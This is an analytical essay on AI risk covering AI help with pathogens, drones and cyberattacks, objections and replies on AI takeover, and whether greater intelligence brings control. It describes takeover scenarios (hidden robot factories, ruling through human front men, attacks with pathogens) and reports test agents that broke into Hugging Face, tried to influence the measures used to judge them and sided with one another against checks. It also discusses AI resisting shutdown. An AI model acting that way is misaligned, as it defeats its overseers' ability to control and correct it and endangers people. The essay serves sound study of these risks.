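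Cars are heavier and faster, and there are far more of them. Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States and gives more than half a million rides a week. According to Fortune, Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance. The result depends on how well the company chose its comparison, but a flattering comparison is unlikely to explain all of an advantage that large.

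The same cars can make mistakes that a careful human driver would not. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says no collisions or injuries resulted, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

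The average crash rate does not measure the risk of many cars failing together, which the freeway incidents point to. One human driver's error does not make the next driver's more likely, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so a situation that one handles badly may cause many to fail on the same night. The freeway incidents did little harm, and the company could withdraw every car at once. But that central control would work against the passengers if an intruder took over the fleet, which would be a cyberthreat.

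The main limits on harm from robots are the number of capable machines and how much people let them do. An AI system can make a million copies of itself if it has enough computers, but each robot has to be built in a factory and needs a battery, spare parts and somebody to repair it.

### Pathogens

Of these threats, pathogens could do the most harm because they replicate. The World Health Organization estimated that there were 14.9 million more deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic shows what a deliberate release could do, even without any claim that the virus was a weapon.

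Researchers can't test that directly, so they test the narrower question of whether AI helps people with no laboratory experience do laboratory work. Results on written tests gave reason to worry. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which published a reflection on the main trial by one of its senior researchers.

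*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. The judges did not know which group a participant belonged to.

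| | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group did no better on the main measure. It had a higher success rate at growing cells, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it succeeded about six days earlier on average. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (less likely) to 2.62 times.

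The trial is decent evidence against a large effect from the models of that time, but not against a moderate one. Only nine people finished the core sequence. If ten people with AI and only five without had finished, the difference would still not have been statistically significant. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind, so there is little evidence of this quality.

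The participants' experience also helps to explain the gap between the models' exam results and the laboratory results. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, presumably because videos show how to carry out the physical steps. The models often gave wrong details for one of the harder tasks, and the novices had to know what to ask and how to recognise a bad answer.

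Chan and colleagues review other studies, whose findings are mixed. A 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. So AI helps much more with analysis than with bench work. Another analysis argues that experts exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill and that current models can accurately guide someone through recreating a known human virus. The second claim is about the accuracy of the guidance, and Hong and colleagues found that novices with guidance still mostly failed.

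The models have improved a lot since the summer of 2025, so the trial may understate what a novice could do with one today. Repeating it with current models would be more informative than another written test, and it would help to include people with some training, who can ask better questions and notice mistakes. No laboratory trial of that kind seems to have been published. In a written exercise run by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists with an AI model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average for plans for a catastrophic biological event, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but none of the plans was fully workable.

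#### Who could do it, and what stops them

Chan and colleagues distinguish between kinds of attacker. Someone acting alone gains information and help solving problems but still lacks the necessary skill. An organised group can pool skills and equipment, so the same information is more useful to it. States gain less in relative terms because they already have experts. Insiders may be the most troubling because they have already passed the checks that keep other people out.

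Two cases support the emphasis on skill and access. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and it tried several times to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. Nobody is known to have died from those attempts, and the cult turned to nerve gas. The anthrax letters of 2001, by contrast, killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent them.

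The other main obstacle is getting the materials. Most people who need custom-made DNA order it from a company, and many companies check orders against sequences from known pathogens. This safeguard is weakening. Chan and colleagues warn that AI can help design sequences that work like a known hazard but look different enough for current checks to miss, and that machines for making DNA in a user's own laboratory are spreading. Better screening would help against attackers whether or not they used AI.

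Designing a new pathogen is harder than copying an old one. Researchers have used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, but no published study reports making an AI-designed human pathogen in a laboratory. To cause a pandemic, a virus must infect people, spread between them and survive outside the body, and an attacker would need slow physical tests to find out whether a design did all three.

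An AI-assisted biological attack that kills thousands looks unlikely over the next three years, because it would require the right people, skills and materials together. It is much less likely than another multi-billion-dollar cyberattack. But a small chance of millions of deaths can outweigh a near-certain financial loss, and the evidence does not establish how small that chance is.

### Harm that nobody can undo

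The Zaporizhzhia drone used a computer that costs less than many phones and killed three people in one strike. Hospital deaths caused by ransomware are so hard to trace that researchers have had to estimate them statistically. Weapons and pathogens act on bodies directly, so an attacker can kill with them without relying on an understaffed hospital or cold weather.

Most cyber damage can also be repaired at a price, but deaths cannot be reversed. Maersk rebuilt its network from one surviving copy, and Binance used its own money to cover nearly all of what its customers stood to lose in the October 2026 theft. The theft of secrets cannot be repaired, because nobody can make a thief forget them, but few such thefts lead to deaths.

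Cyberthreats and physical threats also differ in how well people can learn from failures. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI closed the holes and extended its monitoring. Much of computer security improved through failures that victims survived. This way of learning is poorly suited to dangers whose first full-scale failure could kill millions.

Some cyberattacks can spread much further than a physical attack. An explosive drone detonates once, while NotPetya spread around the world from a single software update. Pathogens are an exception among physical threats because they can spread as malware does and also kill people directly. They keep spreading even if the attacker changes his mind, and no vendor can release a fix the same afternoon, as sometimes happens with malware. The equivalent fix is a vaccine, and the COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months even at record speed.

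### The objection from human labour

All of these threats rest on the assumption that someone is left to run the infrastructure afterwards. This matters for the claim that a superintelligence with an internet connection could destroy humanity. An AI system runs on computers, which need electricity, cooling and replacement parts. People operate the power stations, make the chips and replace failed servers, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running.

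Some of the people who make this point take AI risk very seriously. They conclude that any scenario in which an AI kills everyone and survives must include *robotic infrastructure*, meaning machines that can keep the AI running and build more machines without human help. They argue that this infrastructure must stay hidden, or governments will bomb it before it is finished, and that the killing must be quick, or the survivors will fight back and cut the power.

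The more dramatic scenarios usually rely on nanotechnology. An AI would design microscopic machines that copy themselves and have them built by ordering DNA from a laboratory. These machines would meet every requirement at once. But many people doubt both that such machines are possible and that superintelligence is near, and a scenario that needs both is less likely than either alone. So the people who make this argument also describe a version without nanotechnology. An AI first takes over one country, ruling through human front men. It then builds robots that build other robots, with chip factories as the hardest part. After that, it attacks with pathogens, nuclear weapons and drones.

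That sequence is more plausible than microscopic machines, but also much easier to notice. The robot economy would need to be about as large as the present world economy, which would be difficult to hide. Each step gives other countries and other AI systems time to respond.

The journalist Timothy Lee made a similar case in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He wrote that superior intelligence does not automatically bring world domination, because "you can't control the world without manpower, infrastructure, natural resources, and so forth", and an AI would start with none of these under its control. In replies to his readers, he challenged Karnofsky's argument about huge numbers of AI copies by asking how an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers would build an army.

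An AI would struggle to build weapons factories. Nearly everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and officials would want to meet the chief executive and learn what the factory was for. The workers would figure out what they were making, and some would report it. On a remote island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, which could take years, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could produce small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war.

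One reader replied that an AI could infect an Amazon warehouse, where staff already pack what the computer tells them to, ship whatever it liked, and then trick people into assembling toy drones. Lee answered that he could not see how to get from there to taking over the world. He granted that a superintelligence might think of something he could not, and that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and vital infrastructure. His later review of Yudkowsky and Soares' book, published in Understanding AI, is titled *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*.

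Lee's argument is strongest against a sudden takeover by an AI that starts with only money and an internet connection, and weaker against an AI whose owners have already given it an army. Governments routinely issue permits to arms manufacturers, and the US Air Force is paying for its uncrewed jets.

### Replies to the objection

An AI that understood that it depended on people would have no reason to attack early. It could cooperate until companies had openly built robots that repair power lines and run factories, which they would do for profit. In one version of this argument, the robot economy outgrows the human one, and its owners or controllers outbid people for land, security and political influence.

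This is the best reply because it requires no secret factories, but it concedes that the objection holds for now. The AI would have to remain hidden and in place until the robots are built. Developers replace their models every year or two, so it may be replaced before then by a model that doesn't share its goals. Other AI systems might also expose it or act first. It might attack too early and fail, or be too cautious to ever attack.

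An AI could also leave people alive and direct their work. Most employees do what their employer asks, and a police officer who sees an arrest warrant on a screen usually makes the arrest without asking who entered it. An AI that paid well, or controlled the companies and offices that issue instructions, might not need robots. Software can already hire or persuade people to do small tasks.

The weakness of relying on people is that they can refuse, strike or switch things off, and they could do so together once they knew who was giving the orders. Proponents of this reply think few would, since people rarely coordinate well against institutions they depend on. But the reply shifts the subject from extinction to loss of control, since humanity survives in this scenario. Losing control may be a catastrophe, but evidence for it is not evidence for extinction.

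The boldest reply is that an AI could start with only a few machines. If a pandemic killed nearly everyone, buildings full of equipment would remain, and rooftop solar panels can last 25 to 30 years. A single robot under the AI's control might build a second from salvaged parts, and the two could build four. Modern supply chains are complicated partly because companies want low prices at large scale, so a slower, simpler way of making chips might be enough.

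Whether robots could sustain their own population depends on *R*, the average number of working robots that each robot helps to produce before it wears out. As with an epidemic, the population grows if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Starting with 1,000 robots, there would be more than 10,000 after 25 generations if *R* were 1.1, and about 70 if it were 0.9.

Anything the robots need counts toward *R*, including chips. Salvaged chips could keep *R* artificially high until they ran out. Robots made from scrap would also tend to be less precise than the ones that built them, and so worse at building the next. Nobody has demonstrated a robot that can copy itself from salvaged parts, let alone one that can make the chips. An AI that killed its human workers relying on this plan would be taking an enormous risk.

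The replies are stronger together. An AI could keep people working while it waited for robots, and it might then have millions of machines to build up from instead of a few. If so, the objection is about timing. While people do the essential physical work, an AI that wants to survive has a strong reason not to kill them all. That reason weakens as robots take over the work, and how fast this happens depends more on manufacturers and buyers than on any AI's intelligence.

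### Harms that the objection does not cover

The objection assumes an AI that wants to keep running and correctly judges what it needs. It does not apply to an AI whose goal did not require its survival, or to one that misjudged its dependence on people. It also does not apply to a person who used AI to make a pathogen. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, wanted to bring about an apocalypse, and a group like it would not be deterred by the prospect of power stations losing their staff.

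More importantly, the objection applies only to the replacement of humanity. A pathogen that killed 50 million people would leave more than 99% of the world's population alive, and most power stations would keep running. A swarm of drones could massacre the people of a town without affecting any chip factories. A government could use AI weapons to hold on to power for decades while its engineers kept working. None of these harms requires a robot economy, and people could cause all of them deliberately.

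The same is true of a gradual loss of control, in which people keep working while AI systems give more and more of the orders. The systems' dependence on human labour would protect people's lives, but it would not restore their control over decisions.

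## Does greater intelligence bring control?

AI systems could come to make most of the decisions in a society whose power stations and factories still ran on human labour. The Future of Life Institute uses tigers to argue that people might lose control in some such way once they are no longer the cleverest beings on the planet. The argument takes two sentences but contains several steps:

1. Humans control other species.
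2. Humans have this control because they are more intelligent, not because they are stronger.
3. An AI more intelligent than humans would stand in the same relation to humans as humans do to other species.
4. Therefore, if humans give up first place in intelligence, they may also give up control.

Critics mostly attack the claims that intelligence explains human control and that the relation would carry over to AI.

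### Tigers and gorillas

Stuart Russell makes the same argument using gorillas, in a passage that Transpolitica, a futurist website, reproduces on its page *The Control Problem*. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their species now has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell uses the term *gorilla problem* for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines.

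In one respect, gorillas are a better comparison than tigers. Tigers eat people, so their decline looks like the result of a fight that the more intelligent side won. Gorillas rarely threatened anyone, but they lost much of their forest to people who wanted timber, farmland or minerals and gave little thought to gorillas. An AI could harm people in the same way, without wanting to dominate them.

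Writers draw conclusions of different strengths from the argument. The Institute says only that people might lose control. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) says humanity faces the problem of keeping power forever over entities far more powerful than itself. He quotes the computer scientist Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell asks how people could keep power over such systems forever and answers, "Obviously, we can't."

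Much of the pessimism comes from requiring control to last "forever". A safeguard with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing within a century, so almost any imperfect safeguard looks hopeless over a long enough period. The same safeguard has a 97% chance of lasting three years. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

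### What counts as more intelligent

Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) replies to several critics. One objection, which he thinks hardly worth refuting, is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. The tiger argument, however, is about a machine that is better than people at nearly everything, not just arithmetic.

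Russell responds in more detail to Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, who argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless phrase. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. By Kelly's reasoning, it would be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, even though humans have control over them.

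That is a good reply to the charge of meaninglessness, but it leaves open which abilities matter. Russell himself wrote in 2022 that a single scale of intelligence does not fit AI, because a chess program plans very well and remembers nothing, while a search engine remembers very well and does not plan. He does not expect AI to overtake people at a single moment. "Giving up first place" would then be long and uneven, and machines could be far ahead at programming while still behind at running a shop.

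The definition of intelligence also affects how much the argument proves. AI researchers usually call a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. In this sense, "intelligence enables control" is nearly true by definition, since an agent that reliably gets its way among other agents must have some control over them. But then a system's success in mathematics or programming isn't enough to show that it is intelligent. If intelligence instead means skill at thinking tasks, the claim could be false. The rest of this section uses this narrower meaning.

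### How far human control reaches

Humans control tigers in the sense of determining what happens to them. There were perhaps 100,000 wild tigers a century ago and several thousand now. The number has risen lately in India because people there decided to protect them.

Human control is much weaker over small creatures that breed quickly. Mosquitoes spread malaria, which still kills roughly 600,000 people a year, and no city has got rid of its rats. People eradicated smallpox, but it took a worldwide campaign, and they have not eradicated any other human disease. So humans control animals that are large, few, easy to find and slow to breed, rather than everything less intelligent than they are.

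Unfortunately, people resemble tigers more than mosquitoes in most of these ways. They are large, they take decades to raise, and their phones reveal where they are. But they are numerous, and unlike other animals they can work out what is happening to them and organise against it.

### Why humans have control

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an article in Noema magazine, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two other researchers in AI and neuroscience reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally displace less intelligent ones. They give the example of the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to cause a mass extinction. About three-quarters of all species died out, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. The researchers know of no species other than humans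 that has wiped out a less intelligent one.

They add that when one species destroys another, it does so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. In their view, none of these applies to AI at present. People supply its energy and chips, it cannot hunt anybody, and its effect on the climate depends on the people who build data centres. They think mutual dependence between AI and humans is far more likely than competition.

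The Devonian example shows that a species can cause extinctions without being intelligent, which the Institute never denied. The Institute's claim is about control, and the plants did not control anything, because they had no aim that the deaths of the fish served. A better counterexample would be a clever species that has no control over a stupid one. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, gives one in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Elephants do not rule gnats, and do not obviously have more control over their surroundings than gnats do.

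A published reply to the Noema article accepts that intelligence has seldom decided which species survive. The cane toad's poison, for example, has killed off predators in places the toad has invaded. The reply argues that the differences in intelligence between most animals are too small to outweigh their other advantages, but that humans are so far ahead that the difference became decisive. On this view, humans could not have driven rhinos to the brink of extinction if they were only slightly more intelligent than rhinos.

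The claim that intelligence enables control could well be right, but it rests on one species. Humans are also the only animals with complex language, and they have unusually good hands. With a single case, nobody can tell from the outcome alone which of these features gave humans control.

#### Pooled knowledge

Grace argues that humans are powerful mainly because they share their discoveries and accumulate them over generations, so she thinks the Institute has picked the wrong feature. She imagines a Stone Age genius called Alice and a present-day American of ordinary ability called Bob. Fetching water could take up most of Alice's day, whereas Bob can have drinks shipped from another continent, thanks to inventions that he could never have come up with himself. Grace writes that one human mind by itself achieves "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

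The history of tigers supports her. Human brains have been about their present size for some 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time people living near tigers had good reason to fear them. People gained the upper hand by acquiring guns, roads and governments, not by becoming individually cleverer. Transpolitica's page lists technology, numbers and cunning as the three ways people hold off stronger animals, and only cunning is a trait of the individual.

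Intelligence is still part of the explanation for human dominance, because it seems to make pooling knowledge possible. Gorillas have had as much time as humans to accumulate discoveries but have accumulated very few, presumably because they can't learn, teach and record well enough. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) uses a more defensible version of the premise, in which human dominance comes from superior "cognitive and coordination abilities".

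An AI somewhat cleverer than the cleverest person should not be expected to outdo a whole society in weapons research. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though one of them was John von Neumann, whom other brilliant mathematicians regarded as brilliant. Grace says that people who expect a single machine to do better are comparing it with one human, when such weapons are the work of very many.

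### Would AI systems pool their knowledge too?

Grace acknowledges that her objection is much weaker when applied to a large number of AI systems, which she guesses would be better than people at drawing on humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating.

There are good reasons to agree. A person takes about 20 years to learn a small part of what others know, and eventually dies. A model trained on much of the world's writing can be copied in minutes, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. If Holden Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copies is anywhere near right, the comparison is between a human society and a very large population of machines. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face pooled their findings on a small scale, though far from perfectly.

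Some human knowledge is hard to acquire by reading. People learn it by copying others, as the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial did from videos, and factories use many solutions that nobody wrote down. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so a hundred thousand people who grew up differently are likely to notice things that a hundred thousand copies would miss.

Another question is who benefits from the machines' discoveries. Most people sell their labour and buy what others make, and Grace expects AI systems to work in much the same way. Companies would sell the results to anyone who paid, and the money would go to the systems' owners. The machines would then add to knowledge that people also use. She adds that AI systems should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools. An AI artist would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than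 one using the image generators of 2022.

That is reassuring as long as people can use what the machines produce. It is less reassuring if AI systems do most of the research and only they can follow it. People would still formally own the results, but the machines would increasingly hold the advantage that Bob has over Alice. Separately from its intelligence, an agent's access to the shared stock also depends on whether a society lets it hold a job, own property or be heard.

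### Intelligence and power among people

If intelligence reliably brought control, the most intelligent people should be in charge, and to some extent they are. Psychologists pooling many studies have found a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 between measured intelligence and leadership, and one of about 0.2 between intelligence and income. A correlation of 0.25 means that differences in intelligence account for about 6% of the differences in leadership, with the rest due to personality, family, luck and other factors.

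Grace cites estimates that a person with an IQ of 130, a score only about 2% of people reach, earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence. Elected politicians also seem somewhat cleverer than the people who elect them. Sweden has unusually good data, because nearly all young men there used to take an intelligence test for military service. The median head of a large Swedish company scored in about the top sixth, but hundreds of thousands of Swedes who scored at least as well do not run large companies.

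These figures show that intelligence helps people get ahead but doesn't overwhelm other advantages. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the differences in intelligence between people may be tiny compared with the difference between people and a superintelligence. Similarly, studying which gorilla leads a troop would teach us little about the relationship between humans and gorillas.

Grace anticipates this reply and argues that differences between people are not tiny. In chess, she notes, the worst and best human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, which may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone moving pieces at random. Computers played at amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. Chess ratings reflect years of practice as well as intelligence, so this evidence is not conclusive, but it does suggest that "human level" covers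 a wide range and that a machine could stay within that range for some time.

How much a machine could outperform people depends on the task. No intelligence can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, and weather is so chaotic that even a superintelligence might not forecast it much further ahead than people do. But in contests such as war, litigation or trading, being slightly better than an opponent can make a large difference. Those are also the activities in which an AI would be most likely to gain control over people.

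### When the weaker side steers the stronger

Even if humans control tigers through intelligence, AI may not gain control over humans in the same way. Humans design AI systems, choose what they learn and pay for their upkeep, whereas tigers did none of this for humans. A less capable party also sometimes gets a more capable one to do what it wants.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that a mother and her baby are the only model people have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI.

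But the baby's control depends entirely on the mother's feelings. She decides what the baby eats, where it lives and when to ignore its crying. If she did not care about the baby, it could do nothing to change her mind, and its safety would depend on relatives, neighbours or the police. The example shows that a weaker party can be safe with a stronger one that already wants to look after it. It does not show how to make a machine want this, and Hinton did not claim to know how.

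Hinton's claim that there is only one such model is too strong, because people with less ability often direct people with more. Shareholders who couldn't write a line of code own software companies. Voters replace officials who know far more about government than they do. The Manhattan Project put some of the best physicists alive under the command of an army engineer, General Leslie Groves. In July 1945 dozens of its scientists signed a petition urging restraint in using the bomb, but it made no difference.

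The physicists obeyed Groves for reasons that had little to do with how clever he was. The government paid for the laboratories, guarded the gates and could prosecute anybody who talked, and most of the scientists wanted the project to succeed. An AI has no salary to lose and cannot go to prison. But its developers can retrain it, run it through the same situation a thousand times, delete it, and often read its reasoning before it acts, none of which an employer can do to a physicist.

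Grace shows that most of the standard argument for AI catastrophe still works if the word "corporation" replaces "AI". Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, accumulate power, and can do things that no individual can. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity, so she infers that the argument leaves something out. The omission is probably that corporations consist of people, who need air and water, have consciences, and can resign or report their employer. A company staffed by AI systems would lack most of these safeguards.

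#### How wide a gap can oversight survive?

All of these overseers can understand much of what the experts do, or at least judge the results. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) argues that this is essential. He proposes that theories of government have an unstated assumption of *cognitive comparability*, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and the minds of those they govern.

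Rost tests the idea on existing institutions where one side knows much more than the other. Central bankers understand monetary policy better than legislators do, but legislators have economists on their staff, can see whether inflation is on target, and can change the bank's mandate or leadership. Ancient Rome sometimes gave one man almost unlimited power in an emergency, for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, is said to have dealt with the crisis in 16 days and resigned at once. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator was only somewhat more capable than those around him, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused.

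These checks are imperfect even among humans. In 2012, twelve national parliaments in the European Union objected to a proposed law on strikes and other collective action. The European Commission was legally free to go ahead. It withdrew the proposal, but said this was because the law lacked support among governments.

In ordinary institutions, the checks also fail separately. A central bank may explain itself badly, but a legislature can still question its governor and refuse to reappoint him. Rost argues that when the gap becomes extreme, the checks fail together, because understanding the reasons for a decision, judging an answer and knowing when to impose a penalty all require overseers who can evaluate the agent for themselves. His argument concerns a superintelligence with limited legal powers that is at least trying to do its job, so the problem doesn't depend on the machine being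 hostile.

Rost calls a gap *radical* when overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for these checks to work, so unsurprisingly the checks then fail. He replies that he has not rigged the test, because his criteria produce varied results when applied to real institutions. That is fair, but the important empirical question is how much more capable than its overseers an AI can become before they can no longer judge it.

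The answer depends partly on the task. A passenger who cannot fly an aircraft can still tell whether it landed in the right city. Rost accepts that people could judge an AI by its results in some areas, and suggests confining it to those. But he warns that a sufficiently capable system might influence the measures people use to judge it. The Hugging Face agents attempted something similar.

AI systems could also check each other, which Rost thinks any workable arrangement would need. People already check human experts this way, by getting a second opinion or hiring a rival firm. These checks fail if the systems side with one another, as most of the Hugging Face agents did.

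#### Ants in charge

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what would happen if the stronger party sincerely tried to obey the weaker one. He imagines humans who want to do what ants would want them to do, and writes a series of fictional memoirs, each about a different way of giving the humans their instructions.

In one memoir, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on farms, release them next to ant colonies and spear them. In another, humans are allowed to act only in ways that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, they lead infected ants away from the nest but cannot develop a medicine, and many colonies collapse. In a third, humans try to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences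 ends up sending some ants through space at nearly the speed of light.

Conitzer concludes that there seems to be no completely satisfactory way for ants to instruct humans. Instructions that the ants understand leave out most of what humans could do for them, and broader ones produce results that the ants could not foresee or judge. He adds that people who work on aligning AI may have in mind systems less far ahead of us than we are of ants.

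The comparison with ants assumes the widest possible gap in intelligence. Ants cannot ask questions or follow explanations, but people can often understand ideas they could never have discovered, which is how most of us know about germs. Conitzer's argument is strong for an AI whose ideas nobody could explain to a human. For an AI that is merely much better than the best experts, the relation between patients and doctors is probably a closer comparison.

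Grace and Young describe a less exotic way that people could lose control, by comparing them to a child monarch. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, when he was less than a year old. A child monarch has official power but may be unable to use it in his own interests, because his advisers are so much more competent. People surrounded by advanced AI systems could be in a similar position, even if every law still gave them the final say. But Grace and Young also note that people do not generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at particular decisions.

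### Being able to take control and wanting to

The tiger argument is about ability, but an AI that could take control might have no reason to. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has said that AI systems will not have destructive drives such as self-preservation unless people build them in. The psychologist Steven Pinker has complained that stories about AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

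Russell replies that nobody needs to build such drives in, because they follow from almost any goal. A machine told to fetch something cannot do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, whether or not it wants to live. He therefore thinks "we can always just switch it off" is a poor safeguard against a superintelligence, which would have anticipated the attempt. He compares relying on the switch to expecting to beat AlphaGo, a champion program at the board game Go, by just putting the stones in the right places. But Go players start with equal resources, whereas the people with the switch may start with more, such as ownership of the building that houses the machine.

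Grace doubts that goals lead so easily to domination. She wants some good romance in her life, and controlling the universe would in principle help, but she spends almost no time trying to take it over because doing so would be absurdly difficult. An AI might find takeover easier, but perhaps not so much easier that it would become the best way to pursue ordinary goals.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney treats the question mathematically, imagining an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. At any point, the agent's possible strategies give it a set of *lotteries*, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. In the simplest version, position A gives more power than position B if it offers every lottery that B does and at least one more, written L(B) ⊂ L(A).

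Tarsney then represents ignorance of what the agent wants by picking its goals at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. He proves that such an agent is more likely to choose A, because extra options cannot make it worse off and for some goals they make it better off. If A expands the agent's options in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose A, and will accept some loss or risk to get it. Staying alive and gaining free information are roughly ways of keeping more options open, so the result lends some support to Russell.

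Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, has objected that if power means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, it is trivial that power is useful. Tarsney defines power differently, but he admits that the proofs are fairly elementary. The more serious limitation is that real choices nearly always involve giving something up, and Tarsney proves that in such cases no general ranking of power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will do.

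For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| What the agent wants | Chance of success in A | Chance of success in B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 1 | 5/6 | A |
| To reach one good outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 | B |

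Neither position is more powerful in a sense that would let an observer predict the agent's choice without knowing whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

This difficulty shrinks as an agent gets close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every possible goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to be much more informative about an AI with a real chance of dominating the world than about one among many other powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other possibilities.

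His results don't show how likely any real AI is to seek power. Developers train their systems, so the systems' goals are not random, and training might instil either an aversion to power or a desire for it. Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever topping they suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

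The Hugging Face agents behaved much as this account would suggest, seeking power over the company's systems only as far as it might help them with a test. But they were restrained partly because their goal was small and they had no prospect of anything like absolute power. If Tarsney and Grace are right, an AI's motive for taking control would grow as control became easier to take, so the lack of that motive in weaker systems is limited evidence that stronger ones will lack it too.

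## What intelligence needs before it becomes power

An AI system would need knowledge, time and some way of acting on the world, as well as intelligence, to take control. Writers on AI disagree about whether a sufficiently intelligent system could use its intelligence to acquire the rest.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that talk of superintelligence confuses *capability*, how well a system performs tasks, with *power*, the ability to change one's environment. They think AI's effects on the world depend on power. In their account, humans became powerful by building and using technology, and AI is more technology for people to use. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

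Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they deny that AI's power must grow too, because people decide what a system may do. An accounting program that becomes ten times better at accounting does not gain the right to sign cheques. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

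Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on the forecast AI 2027, disagrees. His reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that within two to ten years AI systems will start to improve themselves in a loop. He expects this to produce models so capable that any earlier list of things AI cannot do will be worthless. Each side assumes what the other disputes. Improving an AI system's design does not remove the need for a second signature on a cheque. The improved system might find a way to forge one, though, and its chances depend on how the bank checks signatures.

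*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the website LessWrong, argues that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power. The most powerful people are seldom the cleverest, but they hire clever people. The essay says that power also takes courage and goals, and that a computer needs no courage, will receive goals from its users, and can hire people and other AI systems. But hiring takes money. Luna, the agent that ran a shop, could hire staff because a company had given it a budget.

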